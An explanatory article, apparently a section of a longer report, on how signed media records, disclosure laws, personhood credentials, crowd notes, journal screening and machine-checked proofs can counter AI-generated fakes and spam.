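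Signed records could be most useful against the liar's dividend. If a politician called a genuine video fake, a journalist could show that a camera had recorded it and nobody had altered it since. But widespread signing would hurt people without such cameras. Suppose that 95 of every 100 videos are genuine and that 90 percent of the genuine ones carry a valid record, while no fakes do. Then only about 66 percent of the unsigned videos are genuine. A bystander's unsigned film of police violence would lose credibility even though there were no more fakes than before.

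### What does the law require?

The EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to put machine-readable marks in its output since 2 August 2026, though systems already on the market had until the start of December to comply. People who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose this visibly, but the law exempts purely personal, non-professional use, which could cover much of what people post on social media.

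Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce serious risks, such as harm to elections. It lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure but does not require them. According to *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026), a draft code of practice encourages records that identify the AI system, the time and the type of edit.

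According to *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026), California's AI Transparency Act requires the AI companies it covers to embed hidden disclosures in the images, video and audio their systems generate, and to offer users a visible label. The law puts most of the burden on the companies whose tools make the content, and a forger who runs a freely available model on his own computer can ignore it.

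### Real people behind accounts

A proof-of-personhood credential is meant to help readers tell a thousand people from one operator with a thousand AI personas, which labels and signed files do not do. An issuer checks, perhaps from an identity document or an eye scan, that an applicant is a real person who does not already have a credential, then gives her a cryptographic key. A website can confirm that the key is valid without learning her name, and can limit each person to one account.

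Even an imperfect credential could restore some of the value of agreement among strangers. In the earlier example of ten accounts endorsing a claim, if the reader's suspicion that a single operator runs them falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, their agreement raises the reader's odds that the claim is true by about seven times as much.

The credential cannot show that its owner wrote a post or reached her opinion independently. Schroeder and colleagues support stronger identity checks but note that millions of people online have no official identification, biometric checks threaten privacy, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. Real-name rules would also endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. The researchers suggest letting verified people post anonymously, rechecking them periodically and charging small subscription fees. A fee of $1 a month would hardly trouble one user but would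 cost an operator with 10,000 accounts $10,000 a month. Most large platforms still let people post without any such credential.

### Crowd notes and a shared observatory

X relies partly on its users to correct misleading posts through Community Notes, a system in which users propose notes and rate one another's. A note appears publicly only if users who have tended to disagree with each other in past ratings agree that it is helpful. This design makes sense for a polarized community because readers have less reason to dismiss a note that people from their own camp have approved.

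Community notes can catch undisclosed AI content. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite an analysis of five years of posts with community notes, in which 11 percent of the notes mentioned AI-generated content, but only 1 percent of the posts' captions did. These figures do not show how many fakes the notes missed or whether readers believed them. Someone might also manipulate the ratings by using several accounts to pose as members of opposing camps.

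Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory" to track operations that spread across several platforms. This network of universities, charities and international organisations would pool evidence about coordinated accounts and publish verified incident reports. It would look for signs that accounts are not acting independently, so it would not have to decide whether their posts were true.

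Real protesters also coordinate, so false alarms would be a serious risk. If one in 100 bursts of similar posts came from a swarm, and a detector flagged 90 percent of the swarms and 5 percent of the genuine bursts, only about 15 percent of the flagged bursts would be swarms. Investigators would need to examine each case before publishing it, or they would mostly be accusing real people.

Accurate reports could also spread distrust. Schroeder and colleagues point out that some operators may welcome exposure because it makes people doubt what they read. Naming the accounts involved would limit that distrust better than a general warning about swarms, because readers could ignore those accounts and still trust others.

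### What can journals check?

Scientific institutions have responded to the increase in AI-assisted writing partly by limiting how much people can submit. In 2025, for example, the US National Institutes of Health announced a limit of six grant applications a year for each lead researcher.

A limit on submissions again gives authors a reason to choose among their papers. Suppose a journal considers only two papers a year from each author. Someone with two papers that each have a 12 percent chance of acceptance will not give up a place for one with a 3 percent chance. But an author who has only weak papers loses nothing by submitting two of them. The limit therefore reduces the editors' workload but does little to separate good authors from bad ones, and it may hold back an unusually productive laboratory.

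Many journals also ask authors to say how they used AI, but this may put honest authors at a disadvantage. LeeYouk cites 13 experiments in which people trusted someone less after learning that she had used AI, even when the rules required her to disclose it. An author who doesn't disclose her AI use avoids this loss of trust unless somebody catches her.

An editor could instead screen submissions with a detector. At *Organization Science*, rejecting every manuscript whose abstract had an AI score above 70 percent would have removed about 10 percent of the submissions since ChatGPT's release and about 3 percent of those later invited to revise. In the filter model this is an improvement, because the rule removes a larger share of weak papers than of promising ones. But authors could get around it by rewording their text, and it would most affect teams from countries where English is not the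 main language.

Checks on the content of a paper are harder to evade. A program can look up every reference, as the audits of invented references did, and some errors can be found from the reported numbers alone. If 25 people answer a question with whole numbers, their average must be a multiple of 0.04, so a paper that reports an average of 3.47 contains a mistake. Editors can run this check on any such paper, regardless of the author's reputation. It will not catch someone who has AI invent 25 plausible answers and calculates their average correctly.

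### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has a much stronger check. An author can write a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program then confirms that each step follows from the basic rules and from results it has already checked. According to the Xena Project's post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), about 45 percent of the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with such proof code.

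Readers can accept those proofs without trusting OpenAI or its model, because the program checks whether a proof is correct regardless of who or what wrote it. They still have to make sure that the formal statement means what the paper says it means, because the program would also accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. But reading the statement and its definitions is usually far easier than checking a long proof.

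A program can check a proof because the proof contains everything the program needs. Most other fields cannot do this because their claims depend on events outside the file. In a drug trial, for example, a computer can confirm that the statistics follow from the data, but not that the patients existed. Somebody has to inspect the hospital's records or repeat the trial, which can take years. Signed records from laboratory instruments could help by showing that nobody changed the data after the measurement, but they could not show that the right sample was in the machine.
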